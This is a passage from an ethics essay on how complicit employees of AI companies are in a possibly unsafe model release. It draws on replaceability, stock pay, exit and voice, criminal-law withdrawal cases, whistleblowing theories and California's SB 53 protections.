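The centrality grades depend heavily on whether someone else would do the work. Few people could replace the lead researcher. A headhunter in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* says only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training. Forbes Croatia's *Velike tehnološke tvrtke žele privući najbolje stručnjake* suggests that perhaps a few hundred people can currently build frontier systems at scale.

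Their pay fits this. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that annual packages for elite specialists in China have reached 20 million yuan ($2.78 million). Meta reportedly offered some researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million in 2025, though its spokesman denied that anyone had received that much.

However, a lead researcher's high pay doesn't show that the model would go unbuilt without her. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. On this view, the extra pay goes to whichever post is currently the bottleneck, and it will move when the bottleneck does. Her pay is therefore evidence that losing her would set one company back in the race, which could happen even if she took her skills to a rival and made it more dangerous. If 200 people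 can lead a training run, each of them has 199 possible replacements, though most of those presumably have good jobs already.

The number of employers matters too. In iFeng's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026), Wei Xiaokang, who used to run recruitment at the Chinese companies ByteDance and Meituan, says that people who can open up a new direction are always scarce. But he thinks even the top hundred specialists in foundation models are now too many for the few companies still competing. Some graduates with papers at leading conferences and internships at top companies can hardly get an interview.

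It is much easier to believe an ordinary engineer who says that someone else would take her job. Anthropic has large numbers of applicants, and Kommersant reports that some spend thousands of dollars preparing for interviews. Companies also keep operating despite high turnover. According to figures 宁 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in one year and lost 785.

If the company can't go ahead with the release without someone in an engineer's post, and a suitable replacement would start in time in 19 cases out of 20, the engineer's centrality is 0.05. The lead researcher's might be several times that. Nobody has measured either figure, and a large number of applications doesn't mean that many of the applicants are equally good engineers.

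It also matters what "in time" means. Leaving a job unfilled for four months hardly affects whether the company ever releases the model, but it may affect whether the release happens this year. If the wrong is releasing the model before anyone has good evidence that it is safe, four months could matter a lot.

The applicant she beat to the job may go to a rival, in which case her decision to work in AI adds one engineer to the industry, even if it adds none to her own company. She would then be right to say "Someone else would take my job," but she would be leaving out that this person now works for a rival.

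### When the substitute is a machine

An engineer might say instead that a machine would do her work. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* describes a company report that AI agents at Anthropic were working six times as many hours as the people directing them by August 2026. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* says each engineer was also making about five times as many changes to the company's code as six months earlier, though the report cautions that more code isn't necessarily better.

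The share of new technical hires who were junior fell from 27 to 9 per cent. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. But the company had tripled in size in a year, so it still hired more technical staff than before. Managers now look more for judgment than for particular technical skills.

This lowers the centrality of someone who mainly writes code, since the company could manage without her or a human replacement. It probably raises the centrality of people who decide what the agents work on. The evidence is limited because it comes from one company's internal data and 17 interviews with its staff, and because Anthropic sells the agents.

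Automation can also increase how much a person contributes while reducing how much depends on her. Suppose the engineer directs agents that work six hours for each hour of hers. If she stops and nobody takes over the agents, seven hours of work stop instead of one. If a colleague can take them over that afternoon, very little stops. Her centrality is then low, but all seven hours that she and her agents have worked on the model still count under a causal theory.

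The engineer might say that AI agents wrote the dangerous part. This is a weaker excuse than that of a man who pays a hitman, because he can point to another person who freely chose to kill. Unless the agents are responsible for what they do, nobody else chose to write the code. The engineer has to answer for what she told them to do, what she let them do unsupervised and what she approved.

The last of these is difficult when there is so much to approve. One engineer at Anthropic described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Lepora and Goodin say that a person should have known something only if it was possible for her to find out. So if nobody could have read all the code, the engineer isn't to blame for missing a particular flaw in it. But she knows she is approving work she hasn't read. She could approve less of it, and the managers who set the pace could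 let her.

### Does safety work make the release safer?

Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety researchers can be expected to do harm by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Ellen doubts that they can keep up as other engineers make the models more complex. Their methods for inspecting and aligning models also help the companies build more useful products, and their discoveries about dangerous capabilities may give colleagues ideas. Managers under competitive pressure can tell them to do research they never agreed to do. Looking serious about safety also helps a company recruit idealistic people, lobby politicians and win customers.

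The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which advertises some of these jobs, disagrees. It replied to Ellen that working at such a company can be the best step for some of its readers, even in a job outside safety. It also advises people to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm, and says the right choice depends on the person and the role.

Another participant in the same discussion argued from replaceability that if a careful researcher turns down the job, someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take it, and the company can still boast of its safety team. Persuasive people who keep warning about the danger may also change beliefs within an organisation.

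Ellen objects to treating this as a decision for one person. She argues that if careers advisers and the whole field stopped endorsing these jobs, everyone would learn that the companies weren't keeping their side of the bargain. She would even prefer the companies to end up with less talented and more dubious-looking staff, presumably because such staff would give them worse cover. A boycott could reasonably aim for this, but a researcher who turns down a job on her own only causes the company to hire someone worse, without the benefits of a boycott.

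Much of the dispute is about what the company would do without the safety work. Suppose the researcher's work halves the chance that releasing the model causes a catastrophe, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and makes it 95 per cent likely that the company will release it. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 1 per cent, or 0.95 per cent. If the company would have been 90 per cent likely to release the model anyway, the risk without her would have been 1.8 per cent, so she has nearly halved it. But if it would have been only 30 per cent likely to release an untested model, the risk without her would have been 0.6 per cent, and her work has made the world more dangerous. (This leaves out what rivals would do in the meantime.)

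Oddly, this means a safety researcher may do more harm at a company that takes safety seriously enough to wait for her approval. But this is true only if she clears models that are still dangerous. A company that will wait for her may also listen when she tells it not to release a model, and she can then prevent the wrong altogether. Her high centrality makes her more complicit if she approves a dangerous model, but it also gives her more power to do good by refusing.

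Neither side has shown which kind of company any of the three is. But a safety researcher can learn from the example to check whether her work has ever delayed or stopped a release, or has always just been finished by the launch date.

The outside evaluator faces a smaller version of the same problem. A company can advertise that outsiders tested its model, regardless of what they found, particularly if few people read the report.

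### "Nobody told me"

According to Pauer-Studer, Kutz notes that employees tend to plead ignorance of their company's larger projects because their own role is modest and peripheral. This excuse is plausible for someone who makes electronic parts in a large factory, but less so for someone at an AI company whose chief executive has publicly compared the danger of AI to nuclear war.

Lepora and Goodin ask whether a person put enough time and effort into finding out what she could have found out. The cook could learn in five minutes what the chief executive said, but she has no way to learn what the safety tests showed, and it would be strange to expect her to try. The engineer might have to ask a colleague for the test results, while the lead researcher could read them at any time. People with more opportunity to find out are more at fault for not bothering, and those with the best opportunity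 are mostly those who contribute the most.

Still, many employees have heard the warnings and don't believe them. People who work on AI have argued online about how much blame this deserves. Defenders say most employees are either sincerely trying to improve the world or telling themselves a vague story about doing so. They accept that some may be negligent or wilfully ignorant, but think most people would fail in the same way. Critics reply that most people don't fail in this way, because they don't work at AI companies. They think anyone clever enough to find a powerful position and ambitious enough to take it has a duty to check what she is using it for.

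The critics seem right that a common failing can be serious when the stakes are this high. But negligence is different from wilful ignorance. An engineer who has never thought about the danger because her work takes up all her attention is at most negligent. If she stops reading whenever an article begins to worry her, she is closer to wilful ignorance, like the shopkeeper who would rather not hear what the crowbar was for.

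Neither description fits an engineer who has read the arguments on both sides and concluded that her company reduces the danger. Suppose she also thinks there is a one in four chance that she is wrong and is doing immense harm. She may have thought about this risk more honestly than any of her colleagues, but she is knowingly taking it, and her sincerity isn't enough to justify it. She would need to explain why the good she expects to do is large enough, and why she trusts her own estimate of it when the company is paying her.

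### What the shares show

The average OpenAI employee received $1.5 million in stock-based pay in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. An employee with that much stock gains when the company beats its rivals. This looks like evidence that she shares the company's purpose, much as a tenth of the loot would give the shopkeeper an interest in the burglary.

It is weak evidence. The shopkeeper's tenth is worth something only if the burglary succeeds, but the engineer's shares can gain value without the company taking any unjustified risk, and they would be worthless if everyone died. She might well want the company to be more careful. But she becomes rich if the gamble succeeds, while other people bear most of the harm if it fails. Owning shares therefore gives her some reason to accept more risk than a stranger would, and perhaps to avoid looking into it too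 closely.

Owning shares is also weak evidence of how colleagues differ. When nearly everyone in an office receives shares, owning them doesn't distinguish an enthusiast from someone who dislikes the company and needs to pay off a mortgage. Even a very large holding may be weak evidence of what its owner wants now. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and helped found a rival, yet he recently testified that he had a $7 billion stake in OpenAI, Forbes Croatia reports.

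The offers people turn down are probably better evidence. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that some of Anthropic's staff had rejected Meta's offers and "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", according to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*. He took this to show a commitment to the mission that money couldn't buy. As Anthropic's CEO, he is not a neutral witness, and an employee who expected Anthropic's own shares to soar might have stayed for the money. Even if he is right, the mission they were committed to was building AI safely. If the company then releases a model without good evidence that it is safe, these employees may share its official purpose but not the one it acted on.

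Pay may be better evidence of how free someone was to refuse. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* describes an engineer whose employer threatens to fire her unless she helps build an oppressive system. It classes her as a collaborator, along with the bank teller at gunpoint. The threat excuses her much less if she can sell a million dollars in shares and other companies want to hire her.

The cook has neither. Wilkins points out in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much* that OpenAI hires its cleaners and security guards through outside suppliers, and that they probably don't receive such shares. The same is likely true of a caterer's staff. The cook needs an excuse less than anyone else in the building, but she also has the best one if she would struggle to find other work.

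## Should a participant stay and object, or leave?

A person may find that she is already taking part in a wrong she has good reason to avoid. She then has two broad options. She can leave the organisation that has gone wrong, which Albert Hirschman (1970) called exit in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, or she can try to change it, usually from inside, by complaining, arguing or protesting, which he called voice.

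The economist Hirschman wanted to explain how firms and states respond to decline. According to *Exit, voice, and ethics* (Keeley and Graham, 1991), his basic premise was that exit (leaving) and voice (objecting) mainly serve the well-being of organisations rather than individuals. But a participant in a wrong has to think about the people it affects. If an engineer's company is taking an unjustified risk with everyone's lives, her duty to those people is to stop adding to the risk and, while she can, to try to reduce it, rather than to make the company better run. If she leaves, she stops adding to the risk but usually loses the position from which she could reduce it.

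How much a participant should do to stop the wrongdoing depends partly on how complicit she is. The Canadian judge Bertha Wilson thought the criminal law should hold a person who withdraws from a crime to "a different standard depending on the degree of his participation". The moral duty seems to vary in the same way. The lead researcher who planned the training of a dangerous model should do more to stop its release than the engineer who sped up the training, and the cook has to do very little.

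What a participant owes also depends on what she would lose by objecting or leaving. An engineer who would lose her visa and have to move her family abroad may owe no more than an honest conversation with her manager. A colleague who could live for years on shares she has already sold can hardly say that she can't afford to leave. But the prospect of loss seldom removes the duty altogether, because some ways of objecting risk little, such as asking in a meeting what the safety tests found. And a loss that would excuse someone from protesting about a polluted river may not excuse her when the possible harm is human extinction.

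### What leaving ends

If the engineer resigns on Friday, she does nothing for the model on Monday, but her earlier work may still help the company. If she found a way to train a model in 80 days instead of 100, the company will save 20 days on each later training run whether or not she is there. The cook's lunches have no such effect once the afternoon is over. So leaving ends a person's involvement most completely when her help had to be repeated, and least completely when it was irreversible, meaning that it locked in later steps. Unfortunately, people whose help was irreversible are often the most complicit.

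Kutz and the causal theorists might disagree about the engineer after she has left. Suppose a member of a gang steals a getaway car and quits the day before the robbery. He no longer intends to do his part, so it is unclear whether Kutz can hold him accountable for the robbery. But the gang still has the car, and if the robbers use it, a causal theorist will say he contributed. The causal theorist's answer seems better, at least if he knew the others would go ahead. The engineer is in the same position if the company uses her method to train a dangerous model two years later.

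On Lepora and Goodin's view, leaving prevents the engineer's grade from getting worse but can't lower it for work she has already done, because the grade depends on what she could expect when she did the work.

### The lookout who went home

Criminal lawyers have had to decide what an accomplice must do to get out in time. In 2007 Paul Formella, a high-school student in New Hampshire, agreed with two friends to keep watch while some other students stole mathematics exams from the third floor. He looked around on the way to his locker, fetched his books, felt that the theft was wrong and left the building without telling the thieves. (He then waited for them in the car park and shared the stolen questions, so his change of heart had its limits.)

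The New Hampshire Supreme Court upheld Paul Formella's conviction as an accomplice. Galway (2008), in *The State of New Hampshire v. Paul Formella*, explained that Formella should have done something to counter his earlier help, such as telling the thieves he was leaving while they could still give up too. He didn't have to succeed in preventing the theft. But because he left silently, the thieves were still encouraged by the belief that someone was keeping watch.

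New Hampshire's rule comes from the Model Penal Code, whose drafters thought the effort required should depend on the help given. Someone who only encouraged a crime may cancel the encouragement by expressing disapproval in time, but someone who supplied weapons has to get them back. An accomplice can instead warn the police or make some other proper effort to prevent the crime. Hawaii has a similar statute, and the official commentary in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Liability for conduct of another; exemption from complicity* also requires more of someone who distributes arms than of someone who offers encouragement.

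*The Defence of Withdrawal* (Brookbanks, 2016) explains that other countries set different requirements for an accomplice who withdraws. In Canada, she must take reasonable steps, proportional to her participation, to neutralise her help or prevent the crime. New Zealand's courts acquitted a man named Pink, who called his companions "a pack of bloody idiots" on the way to a robbery and never went to the scene. An English court has doubted whether an accomplice must take reasonable steps to prevent the crime.

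Brookbanks suggests there may be two defences here. One is for people who renounce the crime, tell the others and try to undo what they did. The other is for people whose early help no longer had any effect by the time of the crime. A causal theorist can easily accept the second, since nothing remains to undo.

The engineer can't use the second defence, because the company still uses her method. She is more like the person who supplied weapons, except that she can't take back what she contributed, because her colleagues can't unlearn what she taught them. She can only try to prevent the harm. At a minimum, she should tell the people in charge why she is leaving, and do it before the next release, while they can still change their minds.

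The legal rule doesn't carry over completely to moral judgement. Courts offer the defence partly to give people an incentive to pull out, and they must either convict or acquit. A moral judgement can allow for partial success. If the engineer persuades the company to add a month of testing before it uses her method again, she has undone some of her contribution, even if a court would require more for the defence.

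### Leaving quietly and leaving loudly

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one, and he left. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. He later said that he had agreed not to tell his colleagues the real reason and had let them believe he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

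Rotblat ended his own contribution, but like Formella, he left without prompting his colleagues to ask whether they should leave too. He had a better excuse than Formella, since he was bound by wartime secrecy and the security services suspected him of spying. Speaking out also might not have worked. Work at Los Alamos continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, even though every scientist there knew of the surrender.

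City Ethics, a website about ethics in local government, argues that resigning has little or no effect on an organisation's ethics unless the person speaks out afterwards, which it calls "voice after exit". Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in 1944, later campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. His departure shows that someone can recognise when their reason for joining no longer applies and act on it, but not whether speaking out when he left would have changed anything.

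Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced online in September 2026 that he was resigning because both companies were "gambling with our lives". He left the industry altogether, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so he stopped contributing, unlike someone who moves to a rival. He also asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down and tell themselves that "it's happening anyway", according to a Turkish translation of his post in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged them to "call for different conditions".

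According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. He said that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, and that he was worried about where the industry was going. The article reports more than 115 million views for the post.

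According to Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, exit on its own sends a crude message, because other people can't tell whether the person had a complaint or just moved away. Coxon's explanation removed that ambiguity, and the money he gave up made him easier to believe. Two senior colleagues who stayed in their jobs, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, also confirmed some of what he said. Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). If they had kept quiet, Coxon would have been easier to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee.

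It is harder to say what Coxon's resignation achieved. Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026) that public attention to the danger surged afterwards, but they also credit the chief executives who called for a slowdown in the same week. Researchers had resigned publicly before. Barrett reports in *AI safety shake-up* (2026) that several people who worked on safety at OpenAI and Anthropic left within a week in February 2026. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that both companies had released new models by 19 November. Coxon's case is therefore good evidence that one person can get many people to listen, but it provides no evidence that losing one researcher slows a company down.

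### Objecting while the work goes on

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed at Anthropic. Stanciuc quotes him as believing that the company "is trying its best", though it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If his work there makes a catastrophe less likely, he may have been right to stay. But does objecting make a person less complicit in any wrong the company later commits?

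Protesting doesn't reduce a participant's shared purpose. Someone who objects to a release evidently doesn't want it, but she didn't want it before she spoke, either. Her protest shows other people her attitude without changing it, and Lepora and Goodin's formula already accounted for that attitude. Protesting also doesn't reduce her contribution if she does the same work as before, like Donohue's getaway driver, who objects to the robbery throughout the drive to the bank.

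Objecting can still make the wrong less likely. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of a reckless release if the engineer leaves. If she stays, her work adds one percentage point and her objections subtract three, so the chance falls to 38 per cent. If her objections subtract only half a point, the chance rises to 40.5 per cent and she should leave. This assumes she would leave quietly, since a public departure might also reduce the chance. Even in the first case, she contributes to the release if it happens, and Lepora and Goodin would say that her objections help to justify her contribution but do not cancel it.

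The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that participants who stay to prevent harm deceive themselves. Writing about officials in Nazi Germany, she argued that obedience is support, whatever the official privately hopes to prevent. Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, tests her claim against two lawyers who stayed. Bernhard Lösener, a Nazi by conviction, helped to draft the Nuremberg laws and fought for the least severe of four versions. He later claimed that this had saved more than 100,000 people of mixed descent. Helmuth James von Moltke, whom the regime eventually executed, advised it on international law, repeatedly urged it in memos to obey that law, and travelled to persuade commanders not to shoot hostages.

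According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Luban disagrees with Arendt and concludes that staying can be right if the person can significantly reduce the harm, keeps her moral resolve and has enough discretion to influence what happens. He judges Moltke more favorably than Lösener, largely because the regime didn't use Moltke's work to commit atrocities. The reviewer adds that people find it easier to make excuses when less is at stake.

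Luban's conditions are useful for an employee who says she is staying at an AI company in order to object, though such a company is nothing like the Third Reich. A lead researcher has discretion over how the company trains its model. The engineer may have almost none, in which case her objections mostly record that she disagreed. Resolve can also lose its effect. Hirschman observed that an official who keeps dissenting becomes predictable, so the others learn to expect her objections and discount them. The company may even get some credit for having her. A spokesperson told the journalist Maria Curi (2026), for *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that OpenAI has "a lot of debate" internally and "that's a good thing".

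An engineer who stays can protect herself by deciding beforehand what would make her leave, and telling her manager. Saunders gives companies in a race the same advice about when to stop. If she has said that she will resign if the company releases the model without an outside review, her manager knows that skipping the review could mean losing her. She will also find it harder to come up with a reason to stay if that happens.

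### Asking the other fifty

Employees may be able to stop a release by threatening to resign together, even if none of them could stop it alone. If the company could replace a single engineer in time in 19 cases out of 20, her manager can usually let her go, so her threat may not worry anyone. But the company couldn't fill 100 vacancies at once as reliably.

At the boulder, too, Ruth couldn't save the town by refusing to join in, but she could try to persuade 11 of the 50 pushers to stop, which would be enough. If 500 people live below and there is a one in fifty chance that 11 pushers will listen, speaking up saves ten lives in expectation (500/50 = 10). The sceptic argues only that refusing changes nothing, which gives Ruth no reason to keep quiet.

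This looks like a duty to organise, which avoids much of the difficulty about making a difference. The engineer can't stop the release alone, so she only has to find out whether enough of her colleagues would act if the others did. They could each promise to stop work on the model once 100 of them have made the same promise. That way, nobody has to resign pointlessly, and people who were privately worried find out how many others are.

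A bystander on the cliff also has a reason to shout. The engineer's duty is stronger, partly because she has contributed to the risk and partly because, unlike the bystander, she has work she can promise to stop.

This duty has limits. The organiser asks colleagues to risk their jobs, so she owes them an honest account of the danger and the odds. The group may also be mistaken, and a large group that is wrong can do more damage than one person. Organising may also do her serious harm. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three outspoken safety researchers. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it wasn't punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks the stated reasons were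 probably a pretext. Whoever is right, colleagues who heard about the firings may now be more reluctant to object.

Wiblin nevertheless believes that staff pressure works, because the companies are afraid of losing people they need. Some evidence supports this. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move the company towards supporting regulation. But OpenAI attributes its positions to the growing capabilities of its models, and executives had other reasons to change course, including a political backlash against AI.

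### Three collective demands

In 2018, Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5 per cent of the workforce, signed a letter asking Google to leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protesters, most of whom stayed in their jobs, had ended their company's part in a project they thought wrong. The project continued, with Palantir and other contractors taking over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge about weapons. The protest may have achieved very little for the people under the drones, but it changed what Google's engineers were contributing to, which matters if complicity doesn't depend on making a difference.

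OpenAI's staff put much more pressure on their company in November 2023, after the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. No company can easily ignore nine-tenths of its staff. But these employees weren't trying to stop their company from doing wrong, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. They were also threatening to carry on the same work at Microsoft, so leaving wouldn't have ended their contributions to it. The episode doesn't show that they would unite against a dangerous release, particularly one that would make them richer.

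The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was about the danger itself. It had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and Nolan later put the number above 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea and Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

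Both companies paused some training in the following weeks. Nolan attributes this partly to the growing alarm, but the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere might have been reason enough. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

The letter is hard to treat as pressure from below, because Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. The signatories also didn't agree on much. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panic. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. The letter probably did that, since every signatory now knows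 of more than a thousand others. But none of them promised to stop working on anything, so it is still unknown how many would.

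## When must a participant disclose, and what is owed afterwards?

If an engineer objects only inside her company, or quits quietly, outsiders still know only what the company tells them. Suppose she learns that the company announced its new model had passed a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, but never ran the test. Her manager says the test can wait. She could tell a regulator or a journalist, and most people would then call her a whistleblower.

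The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* says that a whistleblower is usually an insider who goes outside the normal chain of command to disclose non-public information about illegal or immoral activity, in order to solve the problem. The engineer would fit this description. Jacob Coxon, whom a headline called a whistleblower, probably didn't fit it when he resigned from Anthropic, because AI executives had already publicly described the danger he warned about.

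### Preventing harm or avoiding complicity

The business ethicist Richard De George developed the standard theory of when an employee should disclose. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* sets out his five conditions, which are roughly these:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and concluded that he will do nothing effective.
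3. She has tried the other internal procedures, as far as the danger to others and to herself makes reasonable.
4. She has evidence, or can get it, that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost.

In *Repercussions and responsibility*, Kenyon explains that the first three conditions make disclosure permissible and all five make it a duty. The theory assumes that employees owe their employers some loyalty, which the duty to prevent serious harm can outweigh.

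In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Davis argues that the standard theory fits real whistleblowers badly. They usually suffer for disclosing, some reveal wrongs that cause no obvious harm, and they often fail to prevent anything. He tests his own theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly argued against launching the Challenger in January 1986, and after the launch killed seven astronauts, he told a presidential commission what had happened.

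Davis thinks the duty to disclose comes from the employee's own part in the wrong. On his complicity theory, she must disclose if:

1. She knows about the wrong because of her work for the organisation.
2. She is a voluntary member of it.
3. She believes that it is doing something seriously wrong.
4. She believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she doesn't publicly reveal what she knows.
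5. She is justified in both beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

Both theories can require the engineer to tell someone if doing so would probably stop the release. If the cook found a printout about the missing test, De George's theory could require her to disclose it, provided her evidence was good enough. Davis's theory wouldn't, because her lunches contribute almost nothing to the release, though he could add that she has the same duty as anyone else to prevent a disaster.

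### When telling will probably change nothing

Suppose the engineer thinks a report to the state's attorney general has only a 5 per cent chance of stopping the release. De George's fifth condition then fails, so she may report but doesn't have to. Davis's list has no condition about success, so it still requires her to disclose.

De George's answer looks wrong when the possible harm is very large. If the release adds one chance in 10,000 of an attack that kills a million people, it adds 100 deaths in expectation. A report with a 5 per cent chance of stopping the release saves five lives in expectation, which is a strong reason to risk a job even though the report will probably fail. De George could weigh the chance of success and the size of the harm against what the engineer would lose, instead of asking whether success is likely. That would remove much of his disagreement with Davis.

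They would still disagree if the engineer were certain that the company would release the model anyway. Davis's fourth condition covers only what happens if she keeps quiet. In her case, her work will go on contributing even if she speaks, because the company will keep using the training method she invented. If the point of disclosing is to avoid complicity in the release, it is unclear how disclosing achieves that.

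Davis has a better answer when the wrong includes a deception. Boisjoly could no longer do anything about the launch, but if he had kept quiet, he might have helped his employer give a misleading account of it. Similarly, the engineer's silence helps the company maintain its false announcement. By contradicting it, she stops taking part in the deception, even if the release goes ahead. Davis's answer is harder to apply when the company openly admits the danger and carries on, because she then has no false story to contradict.

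De George's defenders think Davis has misread both the standard theory and the Challenger case. They can argue that honest testimony about one accident may prevent the next, which gives Boisjoly a reason to testify that doesn't depend on his complicity.

Davis's theory also covers only current insiders. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this implies that Edward Snowden and the tobacco industry's Jeffrey Wigand weren't whistleblowers, which many people find hard to accept. It would also let the engineer escape her duty by resigning, even though the public would know no more about the test than before.

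In *Obligatory Whistleblowing*, which is about government wrongdoing, Boot argues that people who do wrong acquire obligations to remedy it, which they may fulfil most effectively by disclosing it. On this basis, the engineer's duty survives her resignation, because she helped to build the model and still has something to remedy. But Boot holds that the duty can be outweighed, and that disclosure must serve the public interest, do as little harm as possible and be a last resort.

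Kenyon complains that both theories treat all whistleblowers alike, and proposes that people with more privilege in society and at work should have a stronger duty. The complaint applies better to Davis, whose conditions don't mention what the whistleblower stands to lose, than to De George, who takes account of it twice. The losses can be severe. After Tyler Shultz reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a regulator, the company's lawyers pursued him and his family, who spent hundreds of thousands of dollars. A lead researcher with shares to sell can withstand that much more easily than a junior engineer on a visa. The lead researcher also contributed more, and *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* argues that different roles in a hierarchy carry different degrees of responsibility.

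### The exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't mention the agreement. Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. Until then, even a researcher who had already resigned could lose a large amount of money by speaking out.

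A few weeks later, Saunders and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites in its discussion of whistleblowers. The letter asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. It also asked them not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommended a federal law guaranteeing that employees can criticize their companies over risks, because employees who fear losing their equity may not tell the government about dangerous work.

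Regulators depend heavily on such people. In at least 90 per cent of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault. Insiders are the people most likely both to contribute to a wrong and to have evidence of it, so this finding doesn't favour Davis over De George.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, gave legal force to some of the letter's requests. Under the text published in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from disclosing certain dangers, or retaliate against her for doing so. To be protected, she must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

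Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing something the section lists, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

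The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects every employee who reports a violation of SB 53 itself. Only covered employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The safety researcher is clearly covered. The engineer may not be, because her job is to make training faster. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators removed contractors from the bill, so the outside evaluator has no protection under these rules if she is a contractor.

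The engineer is in a better position than this suggests. SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. An announcement about a test that never took place could hardly qualify for the exception, so she can report it as a violation. If the company had said nothing about the test, her position would be much less certain, though her work would have contributed just as much to the danger.

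She also has to tell the right person. The law covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee every month, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. Officers and directors must get a summary at least once a quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that the summary requirement doesn't apply to an officer or director whom the employee has accused.

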